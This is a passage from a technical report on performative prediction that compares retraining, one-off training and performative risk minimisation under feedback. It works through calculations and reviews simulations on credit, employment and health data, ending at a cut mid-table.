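ln(starting distance/δ)/(1 − 2εβ/γ)

refits, and then stay that close.

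The batches must be large enough that each sample lies within εδ of the true distribution in Wasserstein-1 distance. Feedback can shift the data by at most ε times the model's distance from the stable point. As long as that distance is more than δ, the sampling error is smaller than this limit. The sampling error and the shift together are then at most twice the limit, which is why the condition includes a factor of 2.

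Apart from logarithmic factors, the required batch size is proportional to 1/(εδ)^k, where k is the number of entries in each record. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 give 2,500 records a round for k = 2, about 310 million for k = 5 and nearly 10¹⁷ for k = 10. The growth is exponential in k because the proof requires the sample to resemble the entire distribution, and covering a high-dimensional space takes a very large number of records.

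A distribution map with a small ε also satisfies the definition of sensitivity for any larger ε, so the developer can put any value between the true ε and γ/(2β) into the formula. The larger sample size that the formula gives for weaker feedback is therefore an artefact.

These batch sizes are sufficient but not necessary. A refit usually depends on a few averages, and estimating those well can take far fewer samples than approximating the whole distribution. Farina and Perdomo's follow-the-leader guarantee avoids the exponential growth, though it applies to a random mixture of the models.

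### When sampling noise cancels the benefit

With unlimited data, retraining beats one-off training in the shifting-average example whenever 0 < |ε| < 1. This report's own calculation, below, shows how many observations are needed for that result to hold with limited data.

As before, outcomes have variance 1 and mean b + εθ, and the loss is half the squared error. One-off training forecasts the average of n base outcomes, which is b plus an error with variance 1/n. Its excess risk, averaged over possible samples, is

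½[ε²b² + (1 − ε)²/n]

The first term is the loss from ignoring feedback, and the second is the loss from noise. The noise term has the factor (1 − ε)² because the mean moves with the forecast. If the forecast is too high by e, the mean rises by εe, which leaves an error of only (1 − ε)e.

Retraining on n fresh outcomes per round gives θ_{t+1} = b + εθ_t plus a new error with variance 1/n. In the long run, the forecasts scatter around the stable point with variance 1/(n(1 − ε²)), and their average excess risk is

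(1 − ε)/(2n(1 + ε))

Long-run retraining therefore beats one-off training on average when

b² > (1 − ε)/(n(1 + ε))

With ε = 0.5 and b = 0.1, this requires n to be at least 34. With b = 1, a single observation per round is enough.

The condition means that retraining beats one-off training exactly when it beats always forecasting zero, which has an excess risk of ½b². The base data are the data that a forecast of zero causes, so one-off training is the first refit from zero. Each refit moves the average excess risk a fraction 1 − ε² of the way towards its long-run value. The excess risk of one-off training therefore lies between those of forecasting zero and retraining, and wherever one-off training beats retraining, forecasting zero without any data beats both.

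The next table gives the average excess risk in thousandths for b = 0.1 and n = 200. The last column is for PERM with the correct ε, where PERM divides the average of the base sample by 1 − ε.

| ε | Smallest n at which retraining beats one-off training | One-off training | Long-run retraining | PERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 2.5 |
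| −0.5 | 301 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| −0.9 | 1,901 | 13.1 | 47.5 | 2.5 |

With limited samples, the sign of ε matters, although it did not affect the excess risk with unlimited data. Self-fulfilling feedback pulls the mean towards a mistaken forecast, while self-negating feedback pushes it away. Stronger feedback therefore helps retraining in the top half of the table and hurts it in the bottom half.

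PERM would be exactly optimal with unlimited data, but at ε = 0.5 it performs worst of the three methods because dividing by 1 − ε, which corrects for the feedback, also doubles the sampling error. Retraining benefits from new data in every round. With a base sample four times as large, PERM's excess risk at ε = 0.5 would fall to 0.6 thousandths, below that of retraining. A larger base sample would also help one-off training, but would lower its excess risk only to 1.25 thousandths, because it would still ignore feedback. Retraining needs at least 134 observations a round to beat one-off training that has unlimited base data.

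Feedback does not always make PERM noisier. In the traffic example of Kirev and colleagues, strong feedback lowered the bound on PERM's excess risk.

### Retraining on the same people

In the results so far, each round of training uses data from new people. A developer may instead keep retraining on one group, such as the test users of an app. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what can be learned from such a group about everyone else. In one of their examples, a company tests a routing model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In another, a job centre in Bavaria retrains a model on its own clients before the model is used across Germany.

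The developer draws n people once, and at most m of them change in response to the model in any round. The ratio m/n is the response rate. Rodemann and colleagues first suppose that only the sample reacts, and bound the retrained model's excess risk on the original population. Two parts of the bound come from ordinary sampling error and shrink as n grows. The third comes from the reactions, and after r refits it is proportional to

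(m/n)^{1/p} × (1 + q + q² + … + q^{r−1}), with q = ε(1 + L_a)

Here L_a is the most the best fit can move per unit shift in the data, which is β/γ in the earlier notation, and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. The earlier sections use p = 1.

The sum levels off if q is below 1, grows by the same amount with each refit if q equals 1, and grows exponentially if q is above 1. After nine refits it is about 2 at q = 0.5, 9 at q = 1 and 75 at q = 1.5. For p = 1, q < 1 is equivalent to the condition ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β that Brown and colleagues found for data that still depend on earlier models.

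If the response rate stays the same, a larger sample does not remove the third part. With 3% of people reacting, for example, the bound stays above a fixed level however large n is. The initial fit has no third part because r = 0, and it has the tightest guarantee in the sequence. Rodemann and colleagues proved that this ordering also holds when the whole population reacts to the final model.

The initial sample is a random draw from the population, so it probably resembles the population closely. Each refit can move the sample further in a direction the theory does not determine, so the bound adds the largest possible movement. The later rounds still help count how many people react. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the initial model and using the observed reactions to estimate how far the population will shift.

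A tighter bound does not prove that the initial model has lower risk, because the bound must hold for every reaction of the permitted size. In the worst case, the sample shifts in the direction of the predictions while the population shifts in the opposite direction. In the shifting average, suppose that b = 1, the sample reacts with ε = 0.5, and n is large enough for noise to be negligible. One-off training then forecasts 1, while retraining on the sample reaches 2.

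- If the population reacts as the sample does, a forecast of 2 causes a mean of 2 and has no excess risk, compared with 0.125 for one-off training.
- If the population reacts with ε = −0.5, a forecast of 2 causes a mean of 0 and has an excess risk of 2, while one-off training still has 0.125.

A developer who sees only the sample cannot tell these cases apart. The initial model is the safer choice if the population might react quite differently from the sample, but retraining can be much better if the sample is representative in both its features and its reactions.

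Reusing the sample also hurts retraining when the reactions match, because the same sampling error enters every refit. In the normal example, retraining on one reacting sample converges to the base average divided by 1 − ε, which is PERM's forecast. With ε = 0.5 and b = 0.1, retraining on one sample takes 301 people to beat one-off training, compared with 34 per round when each round uses new people.

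These results are consistent with the theorems in which retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues assume a fresh sample from the affected population in every round, so each refit measures the population's own reaction. A bank that retrains on each year's new applicants is close to this setting, while a company that retrains on the same test users is closer to the one in *Performative Learning Theory*. When the population reacts, both theories measure success by stability rather than performative risk.

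### The German job-seeker illustration

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bound with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. Of n = 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, m = 1,816 had at least one changed feature 14 days later, a response rate of 3%. A logistic regression predicted who would remain unemployed. They report with 95% confidence that the model refitted to the changed data has a loss on the original population at most about 0.3 higher than its loss on the sample. Sampling error contributes 0.02 of this and the reactions 0.29. For comparison, giving everyone a probability of 50% produces a log loss of 0.69.

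The figure is an illustration, not a test of retraining. The records contain no past predictions, so the 1,816 changes may not be reactions to a model. The calculation also uses the response rate in place of the sensitivity ε, sets two unknown constants to 1, and takes a square root where the formula requires a fourth root. With the stated inputs, the formula printed beside the calculation gives about 0.20 for sampling error and 0.42 for the reactions, or 0.62 in total.

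In a second illustration, Rodemann and colleagues simulated giving job training to between 1% and 50% of a sample of 41,585 people, assuming that everyone trained found work. Their bound grows with the share of people trained, which they interpret as a trade-off between changing people's outcomes and learning from them. By their formula, the reactions alone add 5.6 to the bound at a share of 1%, and more at higher shares. Under their limits on features and weights, no prediction can have a loss above about 5.3. The bound therefore rules out no possible loss at any share they tried, so the illustration can't show whether retraining would have raised or lowered the actual loss.

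### Uncertainty carried between rounds

A model's parameters are sometimes policies themselves, such as a tax rate or a credit cut-off, and a policymaker may want a confidence interval for them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derived the first intervals for RERM in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, and Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended the work in a longer paper with the same main title.

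Both papers split the error of a refitted model in two. One part is the sampling error of the current round. The other is inherited, because the previous model was slightly wrong and so caused slightly different data. For a model with one parameter, Gao and colleagues' formula for the variance is

V_{t+1} = g²V_t + Σ

where V_t is n times the variance in round t, Σ is the contribution of the current sample, and g is the change in the next refit per unit change in the deployed model. In the shifting average, g = ε and Σ = 1, so V_t approaches 1/(1 − ε²), as in the calculation above. At ε = 0.9, the inherited part makes the variance more than five times as large as that of a single fit.

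By this theory, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, regardless of how many entries each record has. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem gives a rate of n^(−1/k), which is much slower when records have many entries. The faster rate requires the data to respond smoothly to the model. It also describes only what happens as n grows in a fixed round, so it does not guarantee any particular accuracy at a given n.

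Gao and colleagues tested the intervals in a simulated loan market. When the lender predicts more defaults, it raises interest rates and safer borrowers leave. In the strong-feedback setting, they drew 10,000 borrowers per round and ran the simulation 10,000 times. Their one-step ERM baseline fits a model once, to data generated under a starting model. Its 95% interval contained the target of that single fit in 95.04% of runs, but contained the stable point in only 4.43%.

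They ran the same comparison with weak feedback, with a simulated programme that supports students the model predicts will struggle, and with a language model whose router chooses between fast and slow answers. The router trains on whichever kind of answer scored best in five attempts, and its own choices determine which kinds those attempts include.

| Setting | n per round | Feedback slope g | One-step ERM covers its own target | One-step ERM covers the stable point | Retraining, current round's error only | Retraining, inherited error included |
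|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, weak feedback | 2,000 | 0.01 | 94.7% | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Loans, strong feedback | 10,000 | 0.57 | 95.0% | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Student support | 2,000 | 0.13 | 95.2% | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model routing | 10,000 | 0.07 | 95.3% | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

(The last two columns give coverage of the stable point. For models with several parameters, g is the largest change in any direction.)

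The inherited error matters only in the strong-feedback simulation. With g = 0.57 there, an interval based on the current round alone should be about 18% too narrow, which would reduce its coverage of the round's own target from 95% to 89%. Gao and colleagues observed 88.8%. Coverage of the stable point was higher because they widened the intervals for that point to allow for the remaining distance to it.

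The 4.4% figure does not measure loss, so it is weaker evidence for retraining than it appears. The reported coverage and interval width imply that the single fit's target was only about 0.011 from the stable point. In this model, a gap that size changes any borrower's predicted probability of default by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Coverage was so low because 10,000 observations made the interval very narrow. With 1,000 observations and the same gap, coverage would have been about 79%. The weak-feedback simulation used 2,000 observations, and with 10,000 its coverage would have fallen from 82% to roughly 36%. Much of the difference in coverage between weak and strong feedback therefore comes from the sample sizes.

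Developers can retrain a model without knowing how people react to it, but they lose this practical advantage when they include the inherited error, because they then need an estimate of g to know how uncertain the result is. If no formula for the response is available, Gao and colleagues estimate g by deploying one slightly altered model per parameter in each round, so a model with four parameters takes five deployments a round instead of one.

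### Prediction intervals under feedback

A bank may care less about its model's parameters than about a range that contains most borrowers' outcomes. Conformal prediction produces such ranges by measuring the model's errors on held-out data and choosing a width that would have covered, say, 90% of them. The method requires held-out and future data to come from the same distribution, but deploying the model can change that distribution.

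Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study prediction ranges that must be valid on the data that results from using the stable model. They measure feedback by L, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit change in the model, which is not the same as ε. When L is below 1, the sample needed for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², ignoring logarithmic factors. This factor is 1 without feedback, 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, any method that guarantees the required coverage in every case must sometimes give a range that includes every possible outcome.

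The proof uses two situations that differ by a small amount d whichever model the developer deploys. Feedback accumulates over the rounds, so the two stable points differ by d/(1 − L). To tell which stable point is correct, the developer must detect the difference of d.

This is compatible with the earlier table, in which retraining did best at ε = 0.9, because the two results come from evaluating the model on different data. Coverage at the stable point depends on how widely the retrained forecasts scatter around that point, and at ε = 0.9 and n = 200 their standard deviation is 0.16. Performative risk depends on how far each forecast is from the mean outcome it causes. That error is typically only 0.016, because the mean outcome follows the forecast.

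Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran a simulation based on real credit data. When ranges were calibrated on data from before deployment, their coverage fell well below 90% as it became easier for applicants to change their features. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, with wider ranges when feedback was strong.

That comparison changes both the model and the calibration data, but fresh calibration alone is enough to restore coverage on the deployed model's own data. The basic conformal guarantee holds for any fixed model at any strength of feedback, as long as the calibration data come from the distribution that results from deploying that model.

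In the shifting average with ε = 0.9 and b = 1, one-off training forecasts 1, and a range of ±1.64 covers 90% of the base outcomes. Deployment moves the mean to 1.9, and coverage drops to 77%. Recalibrating without refitting widens the range to ±2.19 and brings coverage back to 90%. Retraining to the stable point would return the range to ±1.64, so in this example the benefit of retraining is a narrower range.

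## Simulations that vary the strength of feedback

A simulation can combine real features and ordinary classifiers with a programmed response whose strength the experimenter can vary. The simulations below measure whether retraining converges, or each method's loss or accuracy. The earlier lending-market simulation by Gao and colleagues measured interval coverage instead.

### The credit-scoring simulator

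Perdomo and colleagues built their simulator from 18,357 records in a public Kaggle credit dataset. About 45% of the borrowers defaulted. Each record has ten features, and applicants can change three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real-estate loans they hold. Applicants shift these features from x to x − εθ, which is their best response when the cost of changing a feature grows with the square of the change. These changes don't affect whether they default. The bank predicts defaults using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

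Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but did not settle when ε was large. In a version with only two features, both open to manipulation, it ended close to the performative optimum at a small ε and oscillated at a large one.

In these simulations, retraining converged at some feedback strengths above the convergence theorem's threshold. The penalty sets γ at 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the threshold γ/β is at most 0.027. Of the strengths that Perdomo and colleagues tried, only ε = 0.01 was below it. Retraining by single gradient steps also converged at small ε, although none of the strengths met the condition in the theorem for that method.

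A further calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the failures at large ε depend partly on the penalty. All applicants move their features by the same amount, so the response lowers every score by the same number, which the intercept (the constant term in the score) can add back. If the penalty excluded the intercept, the first refit would raise the intercept, keep every other weight and restore the loss that the classifier had on the base data. Applicants respond only to the weights on the three features, which would not have changed, so the data would not move again. Retraining would therefore reach the optimum after one refit at every ε. In the paper's formula, the penalty covers every weight, including the intercept, so a refit cannot correct the shift without changing the penalty.

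Cyffers and colleagues (2025), who judge models on the base data, found that a penalty can also help retraining. They simulated 100 features whose feedback strengths were spread evenly between zero and twice the average. Even the best penalty left some excess risk, and more remained when the strengths varied more. If each feature behaves like a separate shifting average with weak feedback, the excess is roughly proportional to the average of (ε − λ)², where ε is a feature's feedback strength and λ is the penalty. Under this approximation, the best penalty removes three quarters of the excess when strengths are spread as in the simulation.

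### A regression in which retraining changes nothing

Miller and colleagues compared PRM with methods that seek a stable point, running each method 50 times. Their first test was a regression with 20 features x, which have mean zero. The outcome is

y = wᵀx + mᵀθ + noise

where w holds the true weights and m is a random vector of length ε. Deploying θ therefore raises or lowers every outcome by the same amount, mᵀθ. The model predicts θᵀx and has no intercept. The loss is half the squared error.

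The following calculation, which is also not in the paper, shows that retraining never changes the one-off fit. Let S be the covariance matrix of the features. Least squares chooses the weights S⁻¹E[xy], and on the data that θ causes,

E[xy] = Sw + E[x] mᵀθ = Sw

because E[x] is zero. Every refit gives θ = w, whatever the last model was. One-off training gives the same weights, so it ties with retraining at every strength.

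The performative risk still depends on the shift, since

PR(θ) = ½[σ² + (mᵀθ)² + (w − θ)ᵀS(w − θ)]

where σ² = 0.01 is the variance of the noise. At θ = w, feedback adds ½(mᵀw)². Averaged over the random weights in the simulation, this is ½ε²:

| ε | Excess risk, one-off training and retraining | Excess risk, always predicting zero | Excess risk, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | At most 0.1 | Below 0.00005 |
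| 100 | 5,000 | At most 0.1 | Below 0.005 |

The optimum's weights are slightly wrong, but they make mᵀθ almost zero. At ε = 100, even a model that always predicts zero is far better than the stable one.

The two methods that seek a stable point were versions of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. The greedy version deploys after every step, and the lazy version gathers a growing amount of data between deployments. Both came close to the optimum at ε = 0.01 but made no progress at ε = 100, where the two-stage method and derivative-free search did much better. The increase in ε slowed the search considerably but had almost no effect on the two-stage method.

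Both versions of gradient descent started with every weight equal to 1. That model also has an average excess risk of about 5,000 at ε = 100, so moving all the way to the stable point would not have lowered the loss noticeably. The lack of progress therefore does not show that gradient descent failed to find the stable point. The two-stage method also incurs losses of this size while it learns, because half its data come from random models with the same average excess risk, but the comparison counts only the final model.

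The tie between retraining and one-off training depends on the model having no intercept. If it had one and outcomes responded only to the other weights, the full shift would still affect one-off training, but the first refit would set the intercept to mᵀw and remove all the excess risk. Retraining would tie with PRM at every feedback strength.

### PRM on the credit simulator

Miller and colleagues also ran the four methods on the credit simulator, at feedback strengths of ε = 0.0001 and ε = 100. At the lower strength, the two PRM methods reached significantly higher accuracy than the two versions of gradient descent. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million.

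The paper treats this result as further evidence that stable points have much higher performative risk than optima. But at ε = 0.0001 the two are too close for that. The simulation limited the length of the weight vector to 10, so applicants could move their features by at most 0.001 standard deviations. With the penalty of 0.002, the argument behind the earlier distance bound limits the difference in risk to

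(10 × 0.0001)² / (2 × 0.002) = 0.00025

A more likely reason for the accuracy gap is that gradient descent was still some way from the stable point.

At ε = 100, the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate than before. Both versions of gradient descent improved little after 10,000 samples, and derivative-free search never reached useful accuracy, despite extensive tuning. These results are better evidence that PRM can beat retraining when feedback is strong, although the experiment did not include full refits or a one-off baseline.

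### Neural networks that scramble some features

Mofakhami and colleagues tested retraining with a small neural network on the same Kaggle data. The bank rejects an applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus δ, where predictions range from 0 to 1 − δ. A rejected applicant returns with new values for the changeable features, copied from a random record. A smaller δ strengthens the feedback by giving the predictions more influence.

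Mofakhami and colleagues tried δ = 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The convergence factor in their theorem for neural networks is 0.22, 0.86, 3 and 18 at these values, so the guarantee covers only the first two. In line with the theory, retraining converged at 0.9 and 0.7, including in networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units, and convergence became harder as δ fell. They suggest that the network learns to rely less on the changeable features because the same person and label appear with different random values of those features.

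Losses at different feedback strengths are not comparable. The label for default is 1 − δ, so the largest possible loss falls from 0.405 at δ = 0.1 to 0.005 at δ = 0.9.

In this simulation, deployment changes the data substantially even when feedback is weak. At δ = 0.9, at least 90% of applicants get new values whatever the model predicts. Retraining converges easily because its convergence depends on how much the shift differs between models, and here any two models cause similar data. But those data are far from the base distribution, and the size of this first shift matters for one-off training, which would rely on features that deployment has mostly scrambled. A single refit could correct much of the error.

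### Lenders who see only accepted applicants

A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that these missing outcomes can mislead retraining even without feedback. In their example, every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest. The bank accepts anyone whose score θx is at least zero, where θ must lie between 0 and some maximum.

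With outcomes for all applicants, the best fit is θ = 0. But if the bank starts with any positive θ, it sees outcomes only for applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so the next refit raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the log loss over all applicants is 4.5, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0.

They also simulated lending with feedback, using credit-score data for Black and white applicants and a penalty on differences between the two groups' average scores. After each deployment, an applicant's credit score changes by

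ε × (probability of repayment − ½) × predicted probability of repayment

Applicants who are likely to repay gain points, and the others lose points. At ε = 50, an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying and a prediction of 80% gains 16 points. Valdrighi and colleagues ran each method for 400 rounds of retraining, with 100,000 applicants per round, and repeated the runs with ten random seeds.

The simulations compared retraining on accepted applicants alone with retraining on everyone's outcomes, which a real bank could not do. They also tested a robust version that estimates a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying from similar accepted applicants, then trains against a pessimistic loss within that range. At ε = 50, the robust version closely matched retraining on all outcomes, while retraining on accepted applicants ended further from the stable point. Adding data from earlier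 deployments barely helped. The results were similar at ε = 90 and ε = 150.

For the robust version, the rise in loss when a refitted model was applied to the data it caused fell below 0.0001 at all three strengths. The rise was smallest at ε = 50 and differed little between 90 and 150.

The robust version needs a limit on how quickly the chance of repayment can change with the features. A bank cannot learn this limit from accepted applicants alone, but it could estimate the limit by accepting a few people at random. When Valdrighi and colleagues set the limit up to 50% too high or too low, the average distance from the stable point ranged from 0.159 to 0.282, but the average performative risk stayed at 0.336.

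### PERM against one-off training

The most direct comparison of PRM and one-off training comes from Kirev and colleagues, who tested PERM on three datasets:

- **Synthetic data.** They generated 5,000 records with two features and trained a linear classifier on 80% of them.
- **Credit data.** They used a subset of the Kaggle records with equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters, and a neural network with one hidden layer.
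- **Folktables.** These are US survey records, here from California in 2018. A network with two hidden layers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, again with equal classes.

For the real datasets, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, estimated each person's base probability η of label 1. The experimenters then changed that probability according to the classifier's prediction:

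| Data | Probability of label 1 after a prediction of 1 | Probability of label 1 after a prediction of −1 | Strong end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | (1 − a)η + a | η | a = 1 |
| Credit | aη + 1 − √a | a³η + 1 − a² | a = 0 |
| Folktables | aη + 1 − a | a²η + 1 − a² | a = 0 |

PERM was given the exact formula for the effect, while one-off training (ERM) did not use it. Their average accuracies over ten runs were similar when the effect was weak. As the effect grew, PERM became more accurate than ERM, reaching up to 100% when the effect was strong. Kirev and colleagues found the same pattern with five other effect shapes on each dataset.

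### What the widening gap measures

At the strong end of the credit and Folktables runs, both formulas in the table give a probability of 1, so every label becomes 1 whatever the classifier predicts. PERM reaches perfect accuracy by predicting 1 for everyone, while a one-off classifier trained on balanced classes predicts 1 for only about half. But a developer who deployed any classifier and retrained once would see only 1s and learn the same rule as PERM.

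At this end of the dial, every classifier leads to the same data, so the sensitivity ε is zero by definition. The dial measures how far deployment moves the labels from the base data. In the Folktables formula, the two predictions lead to probabilities that differ by a(1 − a)(1 − η). This difference is zero at both ends of the dial and largest at a = 0.5, where it is at most 25 percentage points.

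Kirev and colleagues did not run retraining on these main tests, but retraining's error can be calculated for a simplified case. The next table uses the Folktables formula and assumes that η is evenly spread between 0 and 1, data are unlimited, and the classifier can make the best prediction for each person. Feedback gets stronger down the table.

| a | Error, one-off training | Error, 1 refit | Error, 2 refits | Error, PERM |
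|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.9 | 30.9% | 30.4% | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| 0.8 | 36.0% | 33.8% | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.7 | 40.4% | 35.0% | 34.4% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 46.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the results of later refits alternate between the values in the two retraining columns because some people's predictions keep flipping, but retraining still closes more than three quarters of the gap between one-off training and PERM. At a = 0.5 and below, it closes the whole gap. The widening gap in the credit and Folktables runs is therefore good evidence against one-off training, but weak evidence that PRM beats retraining.

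The synthetic run is different because it uses the self-fulfilling placebo effect. In the earlier example of that effect, retraining kept the one-off answer. It does so here too if each refit chooses the linear classifier with the fewest errors, because deploying the one-off classifier makes it more accurate and no other classifier gains more from the change. At a = 1, the error would stay at about 20%, compared with zero for PERM.

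A refit that uses logistic loss, as Kirev and colleagues did for one-off training, would behave differently. Deployment creates a jump in the labels at the old cut-off. A linear score cannot reproduce this jump, so the refit smooths over it, which moves the cut-off towards predicting more 1s. With unlimited data and an intercept, the first refit at a = 1 would lower the error from 20% to 11% and the second to about 8%. Later refits would bring it towards zero.

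At a = 0.5, retraining in this way would settle at an error of about 23.0%, compared with 25.9% for one-off training and 22.8% for the best linear classifier. The size of PERM's advantage over retraining in the synthetic run therefore depends on the loss that the refits minimise.

Retraining's rank also varies across the further effect shapes. The next table is based on the same assumptions as the Folktables calculation, except that each refit minimises the number of errors. It covers the three main runs and the first four further shapes, all at the strong end of the feedback range.

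| Effect | Probability of label 1 after a prediction of 1 | Probability of label 1 after a prediction of −1 | Error, one-off training | Error, retraining | Error, PERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic run | 1 | η | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Credit run, Folktables run and shape 3 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape 1 | 0.75 | η | 25% | 25% | 21.9% |
| Shapes 2 and 4 | η | 1 | 62.5% | Alternates between 50% and 62.5% | 50% |

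PERM beats one-off training in every row. Retraining ties with PERM in one row, ties with one-off training in two, and alternates between PERM and one-off training in the last.

In the fifth shape, a strong effect produces no gap between the two methods. At a = 0, a prediction of 1 cuts the probability of label 1 to a quarter of its base value, while a prediction of −1 sets it to 87.5%. Most predictions of either kind are then wrong. PERM and one-off training have the same cut-off of ½, so both have an error of about 84% under the same assumptions.

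### Two runs of retraining

Kirev and colleagues used the credit data with two other effects for the two retraining runs mentioned earlier. Retraining matched PERM in one run and oscillated in the other.

In the run that matched, a prediction of 1 changed the probability of label 1 to 0.1η + 0.8, and a prediction of −1 changed it to 0.2η + 0.3. PERM predicts 1 for everyone because that prediction is wrong at most 20% of the time, while a prediction of −1 is wrong at least 30% of the time. But both predictions tend to come true, since the probability of label 1 is at least 80% after a prediction of 1 and at most 50% after a prediction of −1. A fully flexible classifier that started from the one-off fit would therefore stay there when retrained.

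Smoothing may explain why retraining reached PERM's answer anyway. For a person with η = ½, the probability is 85% after one prediction and 40% after the other. A network that smooths over this jump estimates a value between the two, around 62%, so it predicts 1 for some people just below the old cut-off. Repeated refits could then extend that prediction to everyone. The starting classifier could also matter, because retraining would not change one that already predicted 1 for everyone.

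In the run that oscillated, the parameters were a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 0.48 and a₄ = 0.52. A prediction of 1 changes the probability of label 1 to 0.8η, and a prediction of −1 changes it to 0.48η + 0.52. After a prediction of −1, the probability of label 1 is always at least 0.52, so the next refit predicts 1. After a prediction of 1, the probability exceeds 0.5 only if η is above 0.625. For everyone else, the next refit goes back to −1, so retraining alternates between the two predictions forever.

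PERM avoids the cycle by comparing the error that each prediction would cause, which gives it a fixed cut-off of η = 0.375. If η is evenly spread and the classifier is fully flexible, PERM's error is 51%, while retraining alternates between 52% and 63%. One-off training also has an error of 52%, so even with a strong effect, PERM does much better here only than the worse half of the retraining cycle.

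### Effects chosen by the experimenters

In all these simulations, the experimenters chose how people would respond. Four of the studies use the Kaggle credit data but program three different kinds of response, so the differences between their results cannot show how real borrowers behave.

The main PRM methods also used information that a developer may lack. The two-stage method started with the correct form of the response, and PERM started with both the correct form and the exact size. Kirev and colleagues did not test PERM with a wrong formula.

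As in the placebo example, a wrong formula could reverse the ranking of PERM and retraining. In the simplified Folktables calculation, suppose a developer assumes a = 0.7. If that is correct, PERM lowers the error from 40.4% to 33.5%, and retraining reaches 34% to 35%. If the model in fact has no effect on the labels, PERM raises the error from 25% to 36.6%, while retraining leaves it at 25%.

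## Lower loss and its effect on the people predicted

Performative risk usually measures prediction error. It counts a patient who falls ill after a prediction of recovery, but not one who falls ill as predicted. A developer can therefore lower performative risk by making outcomes worse, provided they also become easier to predict.

### Perfect predictions and worse health

In Kirev and colleagues' placebo example at full strength, PERM predicts that every patient's disease will progress, and every patient does get worse, so all of its predictions are correct.

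Suppose again that the base probabilities of progression are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so half the patients would get worse without any predictions. One-off training and retraining give the same predictions in this case, and those predictions also do harm, since 62.5% of patients get worse at full strength. The table shows the changes per 1,000 patients when a developer switches from either method to PERM.

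| Strength a | Prediction errors avoided | Extra patients who get worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 92 | 259 |
| 1 | 125 | 375 |

Predicting remission for everyone would be best for the patients, but it would be wrong half the time.

Two forecasts can also have the same prediction error when one leads to a good outcome and the other to a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both have a squared error of 0.01. If the event is a student dropping out, 1% of students drop out after the first forecast and 99% after the second.

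### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When predictions are self-negating, the most useful one may be the least accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hospital models whose high-risk predictions trigger care to prevent readmission. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of readmission, and that preventive care would cut this to 10%.

- One-off training predicts readmission. The patient gets the care, and the prediction is wrong 90% of the time.
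- PRM predicts no readmission, because that is wrong only 70% of the time. The patient gets no extra care, and the risk stays at 70%.
- Retraining alternates between the two predictions, so the readmission rate averages 40%.

PRM has the lowest performative risk and the most readmissions.

### Measuring the side effects

Tsoy and colleagues study these side effects for a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a drug cures a patient. They measure each rate by its distance from ½. Let s be the cure rate without feedback, θ the forecast and p the rate that follows:

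p = αθ + (1 − |α|)s

The sensitivity ε is the size of α, which is positive for self-fulfilling effects and negative for self-negating ones. In the full model, s can also depend on earlier outcomes, and the forecaster minimises the total squared error over many rounds, with later rounds counting for less.

The first measure of impact is bias, θ − p, the gap between the forecast and the actual rate. The second is mean shift, p − s, the change the forecast causes in the rate.

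The expected loss is (θ − p)² + ¼ − p². As in the biased coin example, a forecaster can lower it by reducing the error or by making the outcome less random. With full information and a single round, the optimal forecast is

θ = (1 − |α|)s/(1 − 2α)

if α is below ½ and the result lies between −½ and ½. Otherwise the optimal forecast is 0% or 100%, whichever is on the same side of ½ as s.

Suppose a drug cures 60% of patients without feedback, so s = 0.1, and let α = 0.3. The optimal θ is 0.7 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.175, a forecast of 67.5%. The resulting p is 0.3 × 0.175 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.1225, a cure rate of about 62.3%. PRM therefore overstates the cure rate by about 5 percentage points and raises it by about 2.

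The squared error falls by just as much if the drug initially cures only 40% of patients. PRM then forecasts 32.5%, and the cure rate drops to 37.8%. PRM therefore helps patients if the drug's cure rate starts above 50% and harms them if it starts below.

Tsoy and colleagues compare PRM with a naive forecaster who always predicts the last observed rate. Predicting this way is one-off training in one round and retraining over many. The table applies their formulas to a base rate of 60% when earlier outcomes have no influence.

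| α | Method | Forecast | Actual rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
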